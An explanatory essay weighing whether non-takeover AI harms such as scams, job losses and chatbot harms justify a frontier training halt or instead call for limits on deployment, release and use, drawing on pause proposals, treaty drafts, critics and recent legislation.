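# Whether non-takeover AI risks call for halting training or restricting deployment

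## What a training halt stops and what a limit on deployment stops

An artificial intelligence (AI) company trains a model, usually over weeks or months in a large data center, before other people use it. Governments can act to reduce harm from AI at either stage. A *training halt* is a binding stop, temporary or open-ended, to training models more capable than those that already exist. *Deployment* means putting a trained model to use, inside or outside the company that developed it. Limits on deployment allow training to continue but control who gets the model, when, and what they may do with it.

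Most campaigners for a halt fear a takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and disempower or kill humanity. Many people find that far-fetched but still wonder whether someone should stop AI, because they worry about fraud, their jobs, or what a chatbot might tell a teenager. Some advocates of a halt hope to win them over. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives takeover as the main reason for a halt. It adds that a halt would also work against mass unemployment and misuse, so people who don't fear a takeover may support it too.

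That addition needs its own argument. Scher and colleagues themselves think humanity could probably survive the other harms, and they acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these losses. Without the extinction risk, a halt would have to reduce crime, unemployment and harm to users better than measures that sacrifice less.

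### The harms that remain without a takeover

Suppose that no AI system ever escapes human control. Nobody has shown this to be true, but assuming it isolates the other harms, which fall into three groups.

*Misuse by people* covers crimes and attacks committed with AI's help. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives an example from 2022, when researchers showed that a model meant to generate therapeutic drugs could instead generate novel biochemical weapons. *Labor harms* are lost jobs, lost openings and lower wages, as when an insurer stops recruiting claims clerks because a model now reads the claims. *Social harms* affect users, people subject to automated decisions, and public debate. As an example, the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, cited a news report of a person who died by suicide after conversations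 with a chatbot.

The institute used its two examples to defend a pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause would have covered neither the drug model nor the chatbot. The institute's point that AI can already hurt people and keeps growing more powerful is reasonable, but the examples don't quite fit an argument about future training.

### One model from training to everyday use

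A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Its developer starts with *pretraining*, the first large run, which sets the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) by having it learn patterns from huge datasets. A government can cap this run or require a permit for it. Scher and colleagues would ban runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic a run takes, and require approval from on-site inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as a stand-in.

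A company can also delay training on its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to a passage from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A cap or a delay at this stage keeps the imaginary model from existing, for a while or for good, but does not affect earlier models.

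*Post-training* is further training that shapes or improves the model. The MIRI draft sets a lower cap for it, 10²³ FLOP, and counts any new training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. Many of those older models are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download their parameters, run them and modify them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using such models, but think they can prevent large modifications. Anyone could use up to 10²² FLOP without asking permission. That is about a week of computing on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each word-piece of text), it is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion word-pieces of new material. Both an honest startup and a criminal group with money could do a lot of tailoring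 within that limit.

Developers use a model internally before anyone outside the company sees it. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover this use, even if a company replaced half its programmers with a model it never sells. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on governments to require embedded evaluators during internal use. These are outside inspectors with employee-like access who check safety practices and report incidents.

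*Release* makes the model available outside the company, either as a service running on the company's computers or as downloadable weights. A *release control* delays, narrows or blocks that step until tests or safeguards are satisfactory. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an international agency to approve large training runs, test models and approve deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

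Officials can restrict a model after its release if the developer hosts it as a service. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the developer releases the weights openly, officials must act before anyone downloads them. In both cases, a control on release doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally or training the next one.

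Other firms then build the model into products, such as a companion app or a tool that ranks job applicants. Product rules and lawsuits can target these products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats content labeling, deepfakes and child safety as ordinary regulatory questions, separate from the rules for frontier models. He also quotes Amodei, who says AI companies should be liable for the harm they cause when they fail to exercise reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI statute. These measures do little about someone who runs downloaded weights at home and sells nothing.

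Some measures apply at the last stage, when people use AI and others are affected by it. A *use restriction* limits what an available system may be used for, by whom or under what conditions. Criminal law punishes fraud whether or not the fraudster used AI. Remedies for harm to workers may hardly mention AI. Axios reported that the economic measures Anthropic proposed in June 2026 include wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a bigger safety net. All of these measures leave the model available and let frontier development continue, and courts in particular tend to act after someone has been harmed.

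The stages are not fully separate, because a rule about crimes committed with a model can change what a company is willing to train. PauseAI, for example, would hold model makers liable for crimes that other people commit with their models, and it lists this among measures that slow AI development.

### A pause, an open-ended halt and a slower pace

The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols in that time, and for policymakers to speed up work on regulators, audits and liability.

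A simple six-month pause had few defenders even among people worried about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog summary of a later debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, found nobody there who would argue for one. Most thought that labs needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. Afterward, the companies would carry on from where they were, perhaps with better chips and a sudden jump in capability. One participant, David Manheim, preferred to pause until there is a regulator that can examine new frontier models, and then let the regulator decide.

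A six-month pause looks even shorter compared with the time the labor market takes to adjust. The Future of Life Institute expected that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than the pause to put in place, and it hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

An open-ended halt lasts until a condition is met rather than until a set date. PauseAI would keep its ban until people know how to build more powerful systems safely and can keep them under democratic control, which could make the ban permanent. The Future of Life Institute adopted a similar approach in September 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition lasting at least until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

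Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last decades if necessary. Their conditions for lifting it mostly concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but they suggest that world leaders may also want progress on unemployment, concentrated power and misuse first. Requiring that progress would make the halt a different policy, because alignment researchers could in principle finish their work during the halt, but it is harder to say when a government has dealt with unemployment.

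A long halt also has to cover more than large runs, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a capability that had previously required nine times as much computation. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) considers this harder than restricting large runs, since inspectors can find chips more easily than they can monitor research.

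*Pacing* means slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In his account, companies would take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, without specifying when to use them.

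One reason for pacing doesn't depend on the risk of takeover. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the industry may have to pace development to give society time "to harden" around new capabilities. Such hardening would help against human hackers as much as against runaway AI. This reason is thinly developed, though. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that forecasts AI progress, acknowledges many reasons to pace but discusses only existential risk in detail.

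The debate over whether to pace or halt AI development is also mostly about takeover, so it may not help someone who worries only about scams and layoffs choose between the two. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects alignment to take many years.

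### What happens to the models already in use

For that person, what happens to existing models matters more than how long the halt lasts. If those models stay in service, the fraudster, the insurer and the companion app can all keep using them.

A training halt would leave most existing AI systems in use. The Future of Life Institute wrote that its proposed pause did not cover "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market." It also asked developers to focus their research on making current systems, including GPT-4, more accurate, safe and trustworthy, so that people could enjoy the benefits while society adapted.

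PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would remain legal, but the number of exceptions may have grown since. PauseAI classes a training run as dangerous if it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, produces a model with more than a trillion parameters, or is expected to produce capabilities beyond GPT-4's. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty puts the number of models beyond 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. PauseAI's proposal has no clause on withdrawing such models. However, the agency it proposes would approve deployments and allow only models without dangerous capabilities, so a strict agency could presumably refuse some models that people use today. Any such refusal would come from the control on deployment rather than the halt on training.

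The MIRI draft is the most explicit of the three. Its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than the computation used to train 50 to 100 models by mid-2025, so developers could not train those models again, but Scher and colleagues would permit "running old models". Governments would have 120 days to ensure that every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s is in a declared facility open to monitoring. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing, and new chips would need tracking and approval. A treaty like this could therefore make old models scarcer or more expensive to run, a side effect the drafters try to keep small.

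Through the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarized, Manheim discovered a "non-trivial group" who would go further and roll AI back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons. This is the only version of a halt that would take existing tools away from people, and none of the three proposals above adopts it.

Scher and colleagues left out controls on *inference*, the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions, because such controls would be more invasive. They say this choice depends on halting training before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control inference as well. By the same reasoning, a training halt alone could prevent non-catastrophic harms, such as a romance scam or the loss of a claims clerk's job, only if no existing model can already cause them.

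## The case that a training halt misses these harms

Many critics of a halt say that existing models already cause these harms, so a government worried about scams or layoffs should act somewhere other than the training run. This *mismatch argument* has four premises:

1. The harm happens when people use AI, not when a company trains it.
2. AI systems that can cause the harm are already available.
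3. A training halt would leave those systems available.
4. Other measures act on the harm more directly.

If all four claims are true, a halt looks like a poor answer. The third is fairly easy to accept, because the main proposals for a halt would let people keep running most existing models. The other three need more care, as does the judgment that a halt would be a poor answer.

### Objections to the 2023 pause letter

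The argument that a training halt misses these harms applies readily to the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Alongside the loss of control over civilization, the letter raised the prospect of machines flooding "our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and automating away all the jobs. Its main remedy for all of these was a pause in training. Measures closer to everyday use, such as watermarking (marking AI output so that people can recognize it), came further down.

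The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and four of the paper's authors objected. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought hype about imagined digital minds overshadowed them. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people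 don't have.

Bender and Alex Hanna later listed such harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). Police who arrest the wrong person because of a bad face match probably aren't using a frontier model, so halting frontier training wouldn't prevent these arrests.

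Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, replied to the letter in more detail in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), published in AI Snake Oil. They matched each of the letter's worries with a version that existing models could already cause. They argued that the hard part of a propaganda campaign was distributing the material, not writing it, and said they had seen no prominent use of open models for this purpose. They worried more about careless use, such as at the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. On security, they noted that users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot on the market.

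Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a pause "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models." They also did not see how anyone could contain models that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, which can treat a search engine differently from a medical app.

The first premise is true of most of the harms in this debate, but two of their own examples fit it badly. Companies building image generators used artists' work without credit or payment, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. Some of that harm happens while a company is making its model. A halt wouldn't compensate anyone for past models, but it could stop companies from doing the same for larger ones.

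Even some advocates of a moratorium conceded that it would not address immediate harms. David Manheim, in *What's in a Pause?* (2023), wanted every country to ban by law, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. He admitted that this would not help with "the most obvious immediate risks and economic impacts of AI". He wanted the ban for that reason, because he feared that governments busy with immediate problems would ignore the larger ones.

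A commenter under the essay thought Manheim's position was still inconsistent. He had called AI an emergency and cited harms that existing systems could do, including a drug-design model that could generate chemical weapons, but a pause at the frontier would have prevented none of them. Manheim replied that governments need to track computing power in both cases, which defends monitoring but not the pause. Another commenter argued that if governments fully enforced the laws against present harms, including copyright and privacy law, companies could not develop frontier models. On this view, a measure aimed at today's harms might limit training more than an unenforced moratorium would.

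### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. These requirements did not include a training halt, but Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

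In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to develop them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards for "even the most basic functions".

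The complaint about settings restates the first premise in official language. It is a stronger objection to a halt than to SB 1047, because a halt typically relies on the same kind of threshold and places far heavier restrictions on anyone who crosses it. The complaint about small models is weaker support for this case, because if small models can be dangerous, a legislature could regulate their development too.

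Newsom explained his veto as a choice about what to regulate. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous 30 days.

### Why jobs and misuse need separate arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, provides a theoretical basis for the mismatch argument. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes. They expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, and conclude that how fast the underlying methods improve does not directly affect what AI does to society.

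For jobs, the case depends on *diffusion*, the spread of an existing capability to more users, products and workplaces. Before a claims clerk loses her job to a new capability, somebody has to build a product around it, and the insurer has to reorganize its work and satisfy its regulators. Similarly, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, the gains from electricity still barely showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their plants around production lines.

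Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of the same lag in AI. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They expect even slower adoption in high-stakes work, because failures there can do serious harm and are hard to foresee. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which comes too late to warn the doctor.

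The survey predates two years of much better models, so it is weak evidence about adoption now. If the theory of slow diffusion is right, existing models will keep affecting jobs for years, and a halt would not prevent that. Slow diffusion also gives workers and governments time to adjust, which makes a halt less urgent for someone worried about jobs. But a halt could still help, because if adoption takes decades, the models that companies train during those decades will eventually reach workplaces too.

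Misuse is different because criminals don't have to retrain a workforce before they use AI. The journalist Derek Thompson made this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), where he accepted the account of slow change in the labor market but was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that attackers can skip the slow process of organizational adoption. They instead base their case on misuse on the *offense-defense balance* (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability) and on how well society prepares.

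Their 2025 essay uses phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords, to argue for putting defenses downstream of the model. An attacker might ask a model to summarize social media profiles and then write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or theft. A filter in the victim's mail system has a better chance of catching the attack, and it also works on emails written by humans.

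Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders often gain more from new tools than attackers do. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders made good use of these programs because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. On this view, a training halt could deprive a hospital's security team of a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the balance doesn't always favor defense, recalling that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet.

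So the claim about misuse could be true of one generation of models and false of the next. Narayanan acknowledged this possibility in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his debate with Ajeya Cotra. He said that if attackers gained ground in cybersecurity as capabilities increased, "maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes." At the time he saw no evidence of this in any domain.

### Resilience instead of a single chokepoint

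Thompson concluded that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may sell. He left "extraordinary" undefined, so Narayanan and Kapoor offered three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as toolmakers and honest users.
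- It bypasses normal democratic processes, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They treat this as a spectrum. An intervention with more of the marks needs a stronger justification, but none of the marks rules it out. They place evaluating models before release low on the spectrum and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

The essay is mainly about restricting access to AI, but the marks apply to training as well. A halt would have the first mark wherever its purpose is to prevent harms from models that don't exist yet. It would clearly have the second, since it would stop every developer because of what some users might do. Whether it has the third depends on how a government imposes it. An overnight order from one department probably would, but a treaty that a legislature has debated and ratified wouldn't.

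Narayanan and Kapoor object on practical grounds to *nonproliferation*, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation took inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although building a bomb requires material that is hard to get. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. A government that relies on keeping a capability away from attackers therefore has a single point of failure. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection fails suddenly, and society has not prepared for it.

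They also expect the restrictions to grow, because to keep the chokepoint closed a government would have to control open-weight models, then access to models that companies host, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls, proposals for mandatory backdoors and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and the executive branch later rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the foundation of online banking.

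They instead favor *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. For cyberattacks, that would include AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and payments to experts who find flaws in their systems. For biological attacks, it would include screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether the attacker used the newest model, an older one or no AI at all.

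The point about brittleness is a good reason not to rely on a halt alone, but a weaker reason to reject a halt combined with resilience, because delay gives people time to repair their defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. The contrast with uranium may also be overstated, since training needs many specialized chips. In the discussion under Manheim's essay, one participant noted that Iran, Russia and North Korea don't produce chips, but doubted that a moratorium could prevent proliferation forever.

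Resilience is also politically difficult, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". They think extraordinary measures tempt officials partly because the executive branch can impose them alone. The fourth premise is therefore weaker than it looks, since some of the better-aimed measures are still mostly recommendations, which cannot protect a hospital until they are carried out.

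### Regulating use and leaving development alone

Investors and free-market writers make a simpler version of the argument. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but doesn't dictate how hammers are made. He says lawmakers likewise regulated websites and browsers but not the internet's underlying protocols. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices already apply when the culprit uses AI, so prosecutors may need training and money more than new statutes. He adds that rules on development would favor large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* also recommends that Congress protect people from harm while safeguarding startups.

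Think-tank fellows Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole had made a similar case against the 2023 letter in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023). They thought existing law and each industry's regulators could probably manage most applications. They also put more weight on what a pause would delay, such as earlier detection of strokes and cancers, and feared it would weaken democracies against China.

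These writers and their opponents have interests or connections that readers should know about, though these don't make anyone's argument wrong. Andreessen Horowitz manages funds that invest in technology companies, some of which would bear the cost of rules on development. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole had just served on an AI commission assembled by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. On the other side, the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023).

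Perault's history is selective, though, because governments do regulate how people make some dangerous things. Manheim points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of new chemical weapons, and American regulators supervise medical devices before doctors can use them. A hammer is also a poor comparison for AI, because hammers are about as dangerous as they were a century ago and AI changes every few months. Punishing misuse works only if the police can find the culprit. Manheim considered much of the misuse he saw in 2023 untraceable, because nobody kept track of who was building or deploying AI.

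The *Stochastic Parrots* statement, like Perault, attributes harm to deployment, but it draws nearly the opposite lesson. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, it says that the builders of automated systems are accountable for them. Perault would mostly pursue whoever breaks the law with the finished product, so a politician who promises to regulate "use" could mean either approach.

### What the premises establish

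A government can often prevent harm by acting well before the point where it happens. Leaded gasoline did much of its damage through car exhaust, and governments dealt with it by limiting how much lead refiners could add, without having to police individual drivers. The first premise is therefore not enough on its own to support the argument.

Critics also tend to conflate three complaints. A halt is *ineffective* if the harm continues at the same level. It is *poorly targeted* if it reduces the harm only by also stopping much harmless activity, or if it does not address the main causes. It is *harmful on balance* if people lose more from it than they gain.

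The second and third premises support the charge of ineffectiveness, but only for harms that existing models can already cause. If an existing model already does the clerk's work and the insurer may keep using it, a halt won't bring her job back. But suppose today's models help a gang defraud 100 people a month, and the next generation would help it defraud 300. A halt would spare the additional 200 people, though not the first 100. What existing models can do also changes every year. Models could produce careless financial advice in 2023, but it doesn't follow that they could carry out a serious cyberattack then.

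The conclusion that a halt is poorly targeted follows more directly, from the first and fourth premises together. A cap on computation treats a model that will rank job applicants the same as one that will help design medicines, whereas a rule about hiring software can single out the first. That precision is an advantage only if somebody passes the rule and enforces it. Otherwise, the cap can still work better, even though it is less precise.

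None of the premises shows that a halt would do more harm than good, because that depends on the size of the harms and benefits. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole list benefits that a pause would delay but don't weigh them against the harm it might prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can make this comparison, since they think that probabilities of AI risk have no sound basis and that the benefits lost to restrictions are just as hard to measure. They rely instead on the principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Someone who accepts that principle may still support a halt, but will want strong evidence first.

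Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would support a pause in AI development if a controlled trial found that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. At first he called pausing "one of the least effective ways to mitigate this risk" and preferred to screen materials and check who was buying them. Cotra then asked what to do about AI development before those defenses were ready. Narayanan answered that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling, if open models lagged behind the frontier, and if pausing would affect attackers' access to the capability. The harm would still occur when someone used the model, but he shifted his position because, under those conditions, attackers might have nowhere else to get the help.

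## The case that each new generation of models widens these harms

Narayanan allowed that a pause might make sense if a new model gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere. Many advocates of a halt expect this to keep happening, and they expect something similar with jobs and public debate. Their *next-generation argument* combines four claims. More capable models make new harms possible and old ones easier to cause. A trained model can be leaked, stolen or copied, so limits imposed later may fail. Officials can police a few training sites more easily than millions of uses. Laws and institutions adapt more slowly than new generations of models arrive.

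Most people who make these claims also fear a takeover, so it isn't obvious how much of their case would persuade someone who doesn't.

### New harms and cheaper old ones

An expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* writes that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale up their systems and are therefore hard to predict. According to *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, in August 2026 because its own tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. No major lab had voluntarily held back a model over cyber risk before. The episode supports the claim that a new generation can bring a new danger, though OpenAI delayed the model rather than abandoning it.

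Old crimes can also spread when they become cheaper. Suppose a scam takes $40 of a criminal's time per target, and one target in a hundred pays $1,000. The average take is $10 per target, so the criminal loses money and gives up. If a model cuts the cost to $5, the same scam makes a profit. If a later model cuts it to 50 cents, the criminal can profit even from more careful people, of whom only one in a thousand pays. A halt would prevent only some of these savings, because companies could keep finding cheaper ways to run old models.

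Better safeguards on newer models, the usual reply to this argument, mostly contain the extra danger that those models bring. A new model might learn to recognize a scam that its predecessor would have helped with, but a criminal it turns away can go back to the old one. Developers can also improve safeguards without training a more capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made this point at the DealBook Summit in November 2026. He said labs could spend a pause making models more reliable, closing *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and helping to patch critical infrastructure. A treaty would have to leave room for this work. The MIRI draft's cap on post-training, for example, applies to safety training too unless inspectors approve an exception.

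A halt would also keep better tools from defenders, such as a hospital's security team. However, finding a flaw in software doesn't fix it. The hospital still has to install the repair, perhaps on scanners it can't switch off during the day, while an attacker can use a new model as soon as it comes out. A halt would give the hospital time to fix the flaws that existing models can find. This only works if the attackers' models stop improving too. If a foreign intelligence service kept training, the hospital would have to defend itself against a stronger attacker using old tools of its own.

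### Leaks, thefts and copies

A company that withholds a dangerous model still has a file containing its parameters. An employee could leak the file, or a foreign government could steal it. If the company sells access, a competitor could train its own model to imitate the original's answers, a technique called *distillation*. In each case, the company can no longer withdraw the capability or cut off people who abuse it.

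Small risks of theft add up. Suppose ten companies each hold a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and each has a 5% chance of having it stolen in any given year. If the thefts are independent, the probability that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in the first year. Over three years it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The 5% is invented, and good security could make it much smaller, but a policy that depends on every company protecting its model for decades is fragile even at 1%.

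A stolen model can also become more dangerous later, because thieves can train it further or connect it to better tools. The testers' judgment that it was safe enough to keep may not apply to the modified version.

A halt would keep stronger models from being built, so nobody could steal them, but it would not protect the models that companies already have. The argument from theft is therefore strongest for capabilities that no existing model has, and very weak for something like a romance scam, which a free model can already write. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the risk of leaks as a reason not to rely on restrictions, but under a halt a leaked model would at least be an old one, and defenders would have had longer to study it.

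### A few data centers or millions of users

Training a frontier model takes large buildings full of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. Misuse is harder to detect, because scams take place in private messages and employers reject applicants in thousands of offices. Catching every misuse of AI would require reading a great many private conversations. Hendrycks's proposal avoids much of this monitoring by pausing only the biggest training runs and letting companies keep selling access to existing models.

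Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." Whether he is right depends on how small a training run the ban has to catch. The MIRI draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100 chips, which draw about 20 kilowatts with their servers and would fit in a basement. A 20-megawatt data center draws a thousand times as much power and is about as easy to find as a factory. As better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, a government that starts by looking for large data centers may have to look for small clusters too. A pause of a year or two might end before that became necessary, so Hodak's objection is much stronger against an open-ended halt.

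The comparison between a few sites and millions of users also leaves out controls on release. The companies that train frontier models decide when to release them, so an inspector who can find the training site can usually find the release as well. Ease of policing is a good reason to prefer a training halt to rules on individual use, but it does little to show whether a halt is better than a control on release.

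### Time for laws to catch up

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, rely mainly on the fourth claim. In March 2026 they proposed a moratorium on AI data centers, which Sanders's office said would "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Sanders made the same complaint about jobs when he appeared with the leaders of several large unions, asking how the country could throw millions of people out of work "without planning what's going to happen" (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*).

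How much a halt would help depends on the kind of law. A ban on sexually explicit deepfakes can describe the forbidden result, so Congress doesn't have to rewrite it whenever a better image generator comes out. A testing standard for dangerous biological knowledge goes out of date much faster, because the testers have to know what models can do. Unemployment insurance is in between, because its rules could stay the same but its budget would have to grow if a new generation of models put many more people out of work at once.

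Congress may also fail to use the extra time. In his Wall Street Journal opinion piece *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders blamed the lack of federal rules on an industry that had spent more than $185 million to prevent them. If lobbying is the main obstacle, slower progress will not remove it, since the lobbyists would have more time too. A halt that costs the industry money until Congress passes the rules might help, and the moratorium would work roughly this way.

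### The data center moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate, would stop companies from building AI data centers or upgrading existing ones. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the high-powered server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need.

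Companies could keep training in the data centers they have, so this is not a training halt. Unlike a halt, it would also limit the computing power available for running existing models. That might matter more to the claims clerk, since her employer is less likely to replace her with a model if a chip shortage makes the model expensive to run. Companies would decide how to divide the chips between training and customers, so it is hard to predict whether training or customer use would slow down more.

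The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met the bill's conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, to ensure that the products were safe and effective and did not threaten the well-being of working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to include policies to prevent job displacement and to share AI companies' wealth with the public. Other conditions concern the data centers, such as union jobs and a local right to refuse a site.

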